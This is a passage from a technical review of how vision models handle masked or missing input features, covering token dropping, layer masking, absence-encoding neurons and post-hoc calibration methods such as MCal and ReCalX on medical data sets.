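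$$\sum_{j\in S}w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The formula works for a set of any size. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we drop the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. A blacked-out patch would still have a token, which would still take a share of the weight.

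Token dropping can only remove whole patches. If the region to remove doesn't follow patch borders, Jain and colleagues drop every token that overlaps it, which removes slightly too much. Token dropping also doesn't work with methods that fade pixels out gradually, such as integrated gradients, whose path consists of partly faded images.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters by comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet and evaluated them on 10,000 validation images. They removed the same patches in the same order for both networks, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. The order was either random or based on a saliency map, which estimates how relevant each part of the image is.

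With half the patches blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which make some sense as descriptions of the black squares. Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias. Depending on which patches were missing, the ResNet classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, while the transformer classified it as a flatworm or sea slug.

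They measured the drift by the entropy of the predicted classes, $-\sum_y p_y\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the fraction of images that the network assigns to class $y$. The entropy is highest, at $\log 1000\approx 6.9$, if the network predicts all 1,000 classes equally often, and zero if it always predicts the same one. As patches were removed, the entropy fell sharply for the ResNet but stayed high for the transformer, whatever the order of removal.

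Low entropy in the predicted classes does not always mean the network is at fault. If every patch is missing, all images become the same input, so even a network that handles missing features well must choose the same class for all of them. But when half the patches of a photograph are still visible, frequent predictions of "crossword puzzle" are hard to explain by lost information. A stricter test would average the predicted probabilities over the images instead of counting the top classes. For a network that outputs the conditional prediction, this average equals the overall frequency of each class, even with no patches left.

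The second test counted how often removing patches changed the predicted class. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, while the transformer kept its original prediction on most images even with large parts removed. A network scores well on this test if it keeps its answer, even when the remaining patches support a different one.

For images whose prediction changed, Jain and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the new class was to the old one. They used WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories, in which a flatworm is closer to a sea slug than to a jigsaw puzzle. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the ResNet's new predictions were unrelated to the old ones, but the transformer's remained related. This is better evidence that a network uses the remaining features,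 although the comparison is with the network's earlier prediction, not the best possible one.

The ResNet showed much the same bias when the replacement colour was the average of the data set, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but left some information behind, so Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph. The effects of the bias were weaker for very large patches, which make the image look less like a puzzle. In another experiment, the researchers removed the people from 21,634 photographs that also showed other objects. The ResNet's predictions about those other objects were more likely to change than the transformer's.

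The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches. An additional experiment separates the two by blacking out pixels for the transformer, as was done for the ResNet. The transformer still showed much less missingness bias than the ResNet, so part of its advantage does not come from dropping tokens. Dropping them reduced the bias further.

### Training with half the patches missing

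Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with a random half of the patches removed from the training images. As more patches were removed in testing, the retrained ResNet kept its original predictions much longer than the ordinary one. The transformer behaved almost the same with and without retraining, so they concluded that transformers don't need retraining.

This seems to conflict with Covert and colleagues' finding, in experiments on Shapley values for vision transformers, that networks trained without masking diverged from their original predictions once more than a quarter of the patches were missing. But the two groups measured different things. A network whose probability for "flatworm" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 has kept its prediction by the first group's measure and diverged by the second's. The second measure matters more for explanations, because attribution methods use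 the probabilities or the scores behind them. Dropping tokens removes the need to choose a replacement for missing patches, but a network that always had 196 patches in training may still predict poorly from 80.

### Eight colours, one explanation

LIME relies on masked inputs, so missingness bias directly affects its scores. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations from 1,000 masked versions of each image, using eight replacement colours whose red, green and blue values were each 0 or 1. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two sets of $k$ top-ranked patches by their Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, a similarity of roughly 0.05.

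The ResNet's explanations for different colours agreed little more than random ones did, so switching from black to blue would have largely changed the explanation of the same prediction. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because a method that drops tokens never uses the colour. This agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would be just as consistent.

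Deleting patches gives some evidence about whether an explanation is correct. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. They ranked the patches for each network in four ways: by its own LIME explanation, by that of an otherwise identical network trained from another random seed, by that of the other type of network, and at random.

On the ResNet, all four explanations changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. Blacking out almost any patches was so disruptive that it made little difference which ones the explanation chose. A method that learns a mask for each image did no better than random either. On the transformer, its own explanation worked best, then the one from the network with another seed, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect. The gap between the two seeds suggests that the explanation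 reflects something specific to the network as well as general facts about classes such as flatworms and dogs. However, the transformer's explanation was both created and tested with token dropping, which probably helped it.

After the ResNet was retrained with missing patches, its own explanation also ranked first. Masked training therefore made the explanations distinguishable even in a network that had to represent missing patches as black squares, although they explained the retrained network rather than the original.

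### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Retraining is unnecessary if a convolutional network can be made to ignore the hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a way to do this, called layer masking, which leaves the trained weights unchanged. It passes both the image and the mask through the network and adjusts them at every layer. For a layer $g$ whose filter is $k$ pixels wide, the adjusted version is

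$$g_{\text{masked}}(x,m)=\bigl(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr).$$

The function $\mathrm{Pad}_k$ first sets the hidden region to zero. It then fills the cells next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this, moving inwards, until the border is $k$ cells wide. In the wall example, the border gets the wall's brightness of 0.6, and the false edges disappear. The filter then runs as usual. $\mathrm{MaxPool}_k$ updates the mask by marking an output as visible if at least one input under the filter was visible. All other outputs are reset to zero before the next layer.

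Near the end, the network averages each of its internal maps over all positions. If a quarter of the positions are visible with a value of 2 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.5. Layer masking divides this by the visible fraction, 0.25, to recover the 2.

With this method, ResNet-50 classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly with half their patches removed at random. The table gives average results as the share of patches removed rises from none to all, for three orders of removal. Higher is better for both measures.

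| Method | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, most salient first | Accuracy, least salient first | Class entropy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 | 2.57 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 | 5.65 |

When patches were blacked out, removing them at random harmed the classifier's predictions more than removing the most relevant ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most relevant patches tend to lie together, so blacking them out produces a blob, whereas scattered black squares look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most relevant patches first did the most harm, as one would expect. Layer masking helped less when the removed regions followed the outlines in the image instead of a grid.

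Most of the improvement comes from the padding. Averaged over the various shapes and orders, accuracy was 0.440 with grey, 0.560 with layer masking and 0.450 with a version that masked every layer but padded with zeros. The padding treats the hidden region as a continuation of its surroundings. This is a kind of replacement value, though much less disruptive than black, so the network does not entirely ignore the hole.

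Layer masking also improved LIME. When Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest, accuracy fell to 0.70 if LIME had removed patches with black, 0.61 with grey, and 0.33 with layer masking. The deletion test used grey throughout, so layer masking had no advantage from matching the test. LIME's explanations also overlapped more with the outline of the object when it used layer masking. The overlap is weaker evidence, because a network may be using the background, in which case a correct explanation should highlight it.

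### Holes in the shape of sunglasses

Blacking out exactly the pixels that show a pair of sunglasses in a photograph leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses, so the class is still obvious. This is an example of the problem with masks that depend on the data, and it is easy to create by accident when testing whether a network relies on an object.

To measure how much a mask's shape reveals the class, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the main object in each photograph and recorded the accuracy. They then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which destroyed the shape but hid an equal area. This uncovered part of the object, so accuracy should rise, but by less if the intact shape had been revealing the class. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so it revealed the least about the class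 through the mask's shape. The replacement colour could also mislead the network, which often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the replacement was black.

Training a ResNet-50 on images with random grey rectangles made it very robust to grey patches, but it still seemed to rely on the shape of the mask for classes such as sunglasses and megalith. Masks drawn at random in training carry no information about the object, so the network doesn't learn to ignore informative ones.

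When masked patches are dropped from a transformer's input, the remaining tokens keep their position codes, which determine exactly which patches are missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore go too far when they write that dropping tokens would make a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape. A transformer trained only on complete images may make little use of this information, but one trained on images with the objects cut out could learn to recognise the gaps. Covert, Kim and Lee encountered this kind of information leakage when they retrained a transformer on images without their top-ranked patches.

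### Dropping patches to find watermarks

Later work has turned token dropping into a tool for finding spurious cues, such as the snow behind the wolves. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) drop each of the 196 tokens in turn and record the fall in the probability of the correct class, $\Delta_k$, which is the patch's leave-one-out score. They then compare the patches inside the box $B$ that annotators drew around the object with those outside it:

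$$\frac{\max_{k\notin B}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\in B}\Delta_k}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second index uses averages instead of maxima.

They applied this to three transformers with the same design but different training. One learned from labels alone. The other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on images without labels, MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of the images. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Training with hidden patches evidently did not make MAE rely more on the object, so robustness to missing features does not rule out reliance on the background.

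High ratios revealed that the networks used watermarks as clues and that, in breast X-rays, areas of chest fat outside the breast influenced their predictions. But a high ratio doesn't prove that a cue is spurious. The classes with the highest average ratios included puck, ping-pong ball and space bar, objects that may fill a single patch or less. In some photographs, the annotators' box missed part of the object. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known spurious cues.

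The use of leave-one-out scores is another weakness, because neighbouring patches often contain similar information. For the network trained on labels, removing the most influential patch lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. The scores could miss a watermark spread over several patches if any one of those patches is enough to produce its effect. Kang and colleagues relate these scores to the Shapley value, in which the leave-one-out score $\Delta_k$ has a weight of only 1/196. The rest of the weight goes to the patch's effect when other patches are also missing.

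They also adopt the claim that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias. Their own evidence is eight masked photographs that the transformers classified correctly and ResNet-50 did not. ResNet-50 labeled a hen as a spotlight, for example, and a brambling (a bird) as a crossword puzzle. These examples illustrate missingness bias in the ResNet, but eight selected images can't establish that the transformers are free of it.

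### What else a patch may be used for

Dropping a token cleanly removes part of a photograph only if the token represents that part and nothing else. *LibraGrad* (2024), a method for improving attribution in transformers, uses token dropping in its tests. One reason it gives for avoiding black patches is that the network may use some patches as a scratchpad for its own calculations, and a black patch could still be used that way.

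Token dropping can also remove patches that the network uses as a scratchpad. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), transformers can use redundant patches for internal computation, and adding empty tokens, called registers, reduces this by providing a separate place for it. If the network does some of its work in a patch of blank sky, dropping that patch may change the prediction even though the sky carried no information about the object. An attribution method would then give the sky a high score, which would correctly reflect the network's use of the patch but be misleading about what the photograph shows there.

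*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that in a ViT-B/16, the tokens most closely related to the one used for classification came mainly from the background. Masking those patches in the image did not reduce accuracy, even when more than half the patches were gone, and raised it by as much as 1.2%. Masking the patches whose tokens were less closely related caused a sharp drop. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into the background tokens inside the network. A map of the final tokens would therefore highlight the wrong places, whereas removing patches at the input, before information has spread, correctly shows that the model can do without the background.

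Nor can every network that divides an image into patches drop them as easily. Mamba models read the patches one after another and keep a running summary $h$, which each patch $x_t$ updates roughly as

$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t.$$

Setting a patch to zero removes the second term, but $\bar A$ still changes the summary. If $\bar A$ is 0.9, ten zeroed patches leave only 35% of the earlier information, whereas dropping those patches would leave all of it. *Dynamic Vision Mamba* (2025) finds that this mismatch harms models that train with zeroed patches and then run with dropped ones.

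Researchers have not settled on one way to remove patches, even for transformers. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) zeroes the columns of the attention matrices that belong to the removed tokens. If the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first token is removed, the remaining weights sum to only 0.5 unless the network rescales them. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) still sets patches to zero, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, blurs regions and processes the image again. Results from these tests are not directly comparable because each removes information in a different way. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) doubt that a network's design needs to change, but the transformer in their brain-scan example received black patches, so that example doesn't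 test token dropping.

### When nothing in the picture is the evidence

All these methods remove something that is in the photograph, but a network can also base a prediction on something that is absent. An Irish setter resembles a Sussex spaniel, so one way to recognise the setter is to check that no spaniel features are visible. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. LIME could score "no fatigue" in the flu example because it was an entry in the patient's record, but a photograph has no patch for "no spaniel snout" that these methods could remove and score.

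Researchers trained a small network to classify images of scattered coloured pixels by whether they contained a green one. The "no green" output had a positive connection to a channel that responded to red and blue pixels and a negative connection to a channel that responded to green. For an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the other pixels, which occur in both classes and don't determine the class. The researchers fixed this by explaining the "no green" output on an image that did contain green. The green pixel then received a negative score, showing that the output depends on the absence of green.

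To look for the same effect in ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a late layer and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel square into a random corner of each. Some squares were random, and others came from images that activated the neuron least. The random squares were a control for missingness bias, since they show how much activation changes when any square is pasted in. In VGG19, a convolutional network, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random squares and to 0.94 with the least activating ones. In ResNet-50 it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03. The drop was smaller in a vision transformer, from −0.14 to −0.18 and −0.24. The squares that suppressed activation often showed a closely related class, such as another breed of dog.

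Correcting a network's bias towards a feature can fail if the correction ignores how the network uses that feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful sticker next to it and no malignant one did. The ordinary network correctly classified only 4% of benign lesions without a sticker. A standard correction, which penalises attribution to the sticker for the "benign" class, raised this to 66%. But the network still used the lack of a sticker as a sign of malignancy, and it correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with stickers added. Also penalising the sticker's negative attribution for the "malignant" class raised this to 43%.

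They conclude that the second penalty largely removes the bias, since average accuracy on images without stickers reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But the sticker still had a large effect, as the same network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a sticker and only 43% of those with one.

Neurons of this kind also make it harder to interpret a dropped patch as "unknown". Suppose a neuron for setters adds 1 for a red-brown coat and subtracts 2 for a spaniel's snout. It outputs 1 for a setter and −1 for a spaniel with a similar coat. If we drop the patches that show the spaniel's snout, the output rises to 1, the same as if the snout were visible and not a spaniel's. But if half the dogs with such a coat are spaniels, the average output given only the coat is 0. Token dropping leaves no black square in the image, but in this example it still turns a hidden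 snout into evidence for a setter. The position codes of the remaining tokens show which patches are missing, so a network trained on random masks could learn to distinguish a hidden snout from an absent one.

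## Medical classifiers corrected after training

Masked training, token dropping and layer masking all require access to a network's internals, which a hospital that buys its classifier may not have. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct only its outputs. Their main example is a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumor" for a complete scan and for one with only some of the relevant patches remaining. Blacking out irrelevant patches instead changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

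Across many scans, masking caused errors in the same direction, shifting predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely to be. One possible reason is that the background of a brain scan is also black, so the network may respond to a black patch as it does to empty background.

### Measuring the shift towards one class

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without masking. Let $q_y$ be the share of complete inputs that it assigns to class $y$, and $p_y$ the share of masked inputs. The measure is the KL divergence between the two,

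$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

Suppose the network labels half of the complete scans healthy and half as tumours, but labels 80% of the masked scans healthy. The bias is then

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19.$$

If it labels 56% of the masked scans healthy, the bias is only 0.007.

When the network predicts all $K$ classes equally often on complete inputs, the measure equals $\log K$ minus the entropy that Jain and colleagues used for ImageNet photographs. It therefore has the same weakness, which is that even the best network gets a nonzero bias when the whole input is hidden. If 60% of patients are healthy, that network calls everyone healthy, and its bias is $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$.

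The measure can also be zero when every prediction is wrong. If a network given masked scans calls all 50 healthy patients ill and all 50 ill patients healthy, the class shares don't change. Averages over a whole data set can also hide errors in a subgroup. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studies prediction sets, which list possible outcomes and should include the true one 90% of the time. On one collection of hospital data, the sets met that target overall but included the true outcome only 82% of the time for a subgroup of patients with few missing values.

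### An affine map on the outputs

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, replaces the vector of logits $z$ with

$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. With $m$ classes, there are $m^2+m$ numbers to fit. The brain-scan data have four classes, three kinds of tumour and no tumour, so the correction has 20 parameters.

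To fit the correction, they hide features of an input $x$ to get a masked input $x'$. They then adjust $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for $x'$ gives a high probability to the class $c$ that the network predicted for the complete $x$. This requires neither the true labels nor the network's internal weights.

In the paper's illustration, the network gives a masked scan a 30% probability of showing a tumour, and MCal raises it to 60%. The odds rise from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. If $b$ alone were responsible, it would multiply the odds for every scan by 3.5, so a scan with a probability of 10% would go to 28% and still count as healthy. The matrix $W$ makes the correction more flexible because it can stretch the differences between logits and let one class's score affect another's.

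The loss for one masked input is

$$\log\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}-(w_c\cdot z+b_c),$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and it stays convex when the exponents are linear in the parameters. The second part is itself linear, so the whole loss is convex, and so is its average over many inputs. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum, as it can in a deep network. In their experiments, 5,000 steps took at most five seconds.

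Sridhar and colleagues' conclusion that fitting always converges to the same optimal solution is too strong. One of their maps is for complete inputs, where the target class is by definition the one with the largest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a larger number always lowers the loss. That map therefore has no finite optimum, and the result depends on when training stops. The guarantee also concerns the training loss, not the KL measure, which, as they note, counts predicted classes and so has no useful gradient.

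The fitted $b$ nevertheless has a close connection to the measure. At a minimum, the derivative of the average loss with respect to each $b_k$ is zero, which gives

$$\text{average corrected probability of class } k=\text{share of complete inputs predicted as } k.$$

MCal thus corrects the overall balance of the probabilities almost by construction, at least on the inputs used to fit it. The measure is computed from the top class rather than the probabilities, so it should be low but may not be exactly zero.

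The bias usually depends on how much of the input is missing. A correction suited to scans with 80% of their patches hidden would be too strong when only 10% are hidden. Sridhar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a separate map for each fraction of features removed and using the closest one for each masked input. They call this the conditioned version, in contrast to a single map fitted with each feature hidden half the time.

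### Eight medical data sets

MCal was tested with three kinds of model. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answered multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made predictions from three tables: PhysioNet, CTG (fetal heart rate measurements) and a breast cancer data set. Removed features were replaced with black patches in images, the made-up word UNKWORDS in text and the column average in tables.

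Sridhar and colleagues compared the conditioned version of MCal with several other repairs. "Replacement" fills the hidden parts of images with the average pixel colour and deletes hidden words from text. "Retraining" fine-tunes the model with each feature hidden half the time. "Built-in support" masks attention in the two transformers and uses XGBoost's own code for missing values. Temperature scaling, an ordinary calibration method, divides all the logits by one number. Platt scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift. As in their paper, the table shows the KL measure multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the shares of features removed. Lower values are better.

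| Data set | No repair | Replacement | Retraining | Built-in support | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 118 | 151 | 0.67 | 140 | 116 | 127 | 7.43 |
| Chest X-rays | 170 | 97 | 26.7 | 150 | 165 | 202 | 8.82 |
| Breast tissue | 187 | 420 | 21.9 | 154 | 186 | 166 | 4.29 |
| MedQA | 161 | 150 | 170 | 26.8 | 157 | 94.8 | 0.94 |
| MedMCQA | 189 | 259 | 152 | 140 | 781 | 113 | 9.01 |
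| PhysioNet | 117 | 120 | 5.59 | 81.4 | 117 | 119 | 5.01 |
| Breast cancer | 102 | 144 | 5.68 | 213 | 102 | 108 | 0.02 |
| CTG | 106 | 70.2 | 6.61 | 285 | 106 | 92 | 3.35 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight data sets. The exception is brain scans, where retraining has less than a tenth of MCal's bias. Retraining is nearly as good as MCal on PhysioNet, but it does little to reduce the language model's bias, which rises slightly on one collection and falls by a fifth on the other.

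Built-in support for missing features made the bias worse on three data sets. In XGBoost, it doubled the bias on the breast cancer data and almost tripled it on CTG, possibly because a code for missing values is reliable only if some values were missing from the training data. On brain scans, masking the transformer's attention produced slightly more bias than using black patches.

Some of the numbers may be unreliable. Temperature scaling cannot change which class has the largest logit, so its bias should match that of the uncorrected model on the same masked inputs. It roughly does, except on MedMCQA, where the difference (781 against 189) is probably an error. For tabular data, replacement and ordinary removal are both described as using column averages, yet their results differ by as much as 42. These discrepancies are far too small to explain MCal's advantage over the uncorrected model,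 but they are a reason not to read much into the small gap between MCal and retraining on PhysioNet.

The comparison with Platt scaling is also weaker evidence about the matrix $W$ than it appears. The breast cancer data have only two classes, benign and malignant, so Platt scaling is as flexible as MCal, because either can turn the two logits into any weighted sum plus a constant. The difference between 108 and 0.02 must therefore come from how the corrections were fitted, such as whether fitting used masked inputs or a separate map for each fraction of hidden features.

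The conditioned version has a similar advantage over retraining, since it uses up to 16 specialised maps while retraining produces one model for all masks. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal map typically does worse than retraining. In longer runs on the tabular data, retraining sometimes beat MCal, though a single map sometimes beat retraining. A fairer test would fit the same set of maps on top of the retrained model.

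### How superficial the bias is

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias can be treated as "a superficial artifact of the model's output space" rather than a deep flaw in how the network represents its input. They use "superficial" to mean that a linear correction of the logits is enough.

The KL measure alone can't support this claim, because it doesn't measure whether individual predictions are right. Accuracy is better evidence, because if an affine map makes more predictions correct, the uncorrected logits must still have distinguished the classes, but with the boundary in the wrong place. In a synthetic example with three classes, MCal raised accuracy from 59% to 93%. On the real data, Sridhar and colleagues report that it improved accuracy at every share of removed features. The caption to the same results in an earlier version of the paper is more cautious,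 describing accuracy as improved or competitive, and occasionally lower because MCal copies the network's mistakes on complete inputs.

An affine map cannot restore information that the network has lost. If black patches disrupt the early layers so badly that a scan with a visible tumour and a healthy scan produce the same logits, every function of those logits gives both scans the same diagnosis. A retrained network could still learn to use the visible tumour. Retraining's large lead on brain scans would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the lead is in the KL measure rather than accuracy. To test the explanation, one could compare the corrected network's accuracy at each share of hidden patches with that of a network trained specifically for that share.

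The medical tasks may also be unusually easy to correct. Shifting a few logits can largely remove a skew towards "healthy" among four classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the map would have about a million parameters and could easily overfit a small set of examples. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of $W$ in such cases, and they acknowledge that some models' bias may be harder to remove with a linear map.

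### Calibrating confidence at each level of masking

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, provide a way to separate lost information from badly scaled outputs. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the scans to which it gives a 70% probability of a tumour do show one. They define the predictive power of a subset of features as the drop in average cross-entropy when the model receives those features instead of a completely masked input. Let $f_S$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. They prove that

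$$v(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Y)\,\|\,f_\emptyset\bigr)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term is the error of the output when everything is hidden. The mutual information $I(f_S;Y)$ measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the outcome. $\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the actual frequencies and the model's probabilities.

To see how the terms interact, suppose half of all masked scans look suspicious, and 80% of these come from patients with a tumour, compared with 20% of the others. The model gives the suspicious scans a tumour probability of 40% and the others 5%, so it classifies every patient as healthy. When the whole scan is hidden, it correctly outputs 50%, so the first term is zero. The table compares the best temperature with the best affine map.

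| Correction | Output for suspicious scans | Output for other scans | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Temperature | 46% | 25% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Affine map | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.19 |

Before correction, the visible patches seem worse than useless, although the output separates the two groups perfectly. The mutual information is 0.19 in every row, and no correction can raise it. If a better network could have used the same patches to identify two slightly different groups with risks of 95% and 5%, correction could not recover that distinction. A model that outputs 50% for every masked scan is perfectly calibrated but has no predictive power. Robustness to missing features therefore requires more than calibration, because the conditional prediction also uses all the information in the visible features.

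ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, divides the share of hidden features into ten levels and fits a temperature for each, using the true labels. Unlike MCal, it never changes the predicted class, so in the brain-scan example it could make the network less confident in "healthy" but could not change the answer to "tumor". Decker and colleagues chose this restriction because arbitrary changes to the output might distort the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe.

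The formal requirement is that a correction preserve the mutual information between the output and the outcome. This is a weak requirement, since swapping the labels "tumor" and "healthy" would also satisfy it. ReCalX stays close to the original model because temperatures preserve the ranking of the classes. As a result, it leaves a systematic skew in place, as the second row of the table shows.

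In the ReCalX experiments, ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only on complete inputs, sometimes made calibration on masked inputs worse. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with hidden pixels set to zero, the largest calibration error at any masking level was 0.262 without correction, 0.306 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.008 with ReCalX. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.418, 0.181 and 0.013. ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80 to 97% for the image models, but by 7 to 92% for networks trained on tables.

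Calibration usually got worse as more features disappeared, except in ResNet-50, whose calibration errors were largest when only a small part of the image was missing. This supports fitting a separate correction for each level of missingness, which both groups found useful. About 200 validation examples, each masked in ten ways, were enough to fit each temperature.

### Whether the explanations improve

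Improving a classifier's outputs on masked inputs doesn't necessarily change how an explanation ranks the patches. If a two-class network outputs the log-odds $\ell$ of a tumour, and the correction applies the same affine map, $a\ell+c$, to every input, then $c$ cancels in the differences in the Shapley formula and $a$ multiplies every score. The ranking stays the same if $a$ is positive. It can change if there are more classes, if the scores explain probabilities instead of log-odds, or if the map depends on how many features are hidden.

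Sridhar and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier with a single MCal map. Correction lowered sufficiency, the drop in the output when only the top-ranked patches remain. They interpret this as better explanations, in line with the usual standard. Correction also lowered comprehensiveness, which they call sensitivity. They take this as a sign of a more robust model, but by the usual standard it means worse explanations.

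Both scores could fall simply because the outputs vary less. The plotted values go above 10, while a drop in probability can't exceed 1, so the scores are evidently in logits. A correction that halved every logit would halve both scores without changing the ranking. MCal may still have had a real effect, but the comparison would be more convincing if it rescaled the outputs first or tested both sets of rankings on the same model.

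Decker and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because their test does not rely on the corrected outputs. They averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples to rank the features of several tables, then removed the top-ranked features and trained new models without them. On an electricity data set, removing the top three raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from the corrected model and by 24% when it came from the original. The corrected ranking better identified features that carry information about the outcome. The original model may still have relied on other features, but training a new model cannot show whether it did.

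ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the input changed very slightly. Stability improved in all 48 combinations of model, attribution method, type of replacement and measure, although in one case the score only went from 0.777 to 0.776. Since consistent explanations can still be wrong, this test is useful mainly as a check that the correction does no harm.

Their theorem about individual explanations adds little in practice. It says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between an explanation and the one a perfectly calibrated model would give is at most

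$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all subsets. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4, whatever the calibration.

The evidence for language models comes from a single case study, in which Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, on selected MedQA questions. In one question, the model had to choose the drug that caused a patient's symptoms. After correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. The new weighting looks more sensible to a doctor, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

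MCal is fitted to the network's own predictions, so an auditor can still see the network's mistakes on complete scans, as with the surrogates trained on a network's outputs. But MCal uses only the predicted class, not its probability, and this can distort its explanations. Suppose several complete scans look identical once masked, and the network gives each complete scan a 55% probability of showing a tumour. A surrogate trained on the probabilities would output 55% for the masked scan, while MCal's loss is lowest at 100%. Hiding part of the scan could then make the model more confident, and the hidden patches would wrongly appear to be evidence against a tumour. Fitting MCal to the original probabilities would remove this distortion and keep the loss convex.

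## Benchmarks that score explanations by deleting features

Decker and colleagues tested their feature rankings by removing the top features and training new models on the rest. Their test resembles benchmarks for image explanations, whose designers disagree about whether to retrain, what to replace deleted pixels with and what order to delete them in. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), some evaluations relied on subjective human judgement, while Samek and colleagues proposed deleting features in order of their scores and measuring how far accuracy falls.

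The deletion and insertion tests apply this idea to single predictions. Let $u_1,\dots,u_d$ be the features from the highest score to the lowest, and let $\Pi(x,A)$ be the input $x$ with the features in $A$ replaced. Up to a constant factor, *Back to the Baseline* defines the two scores as

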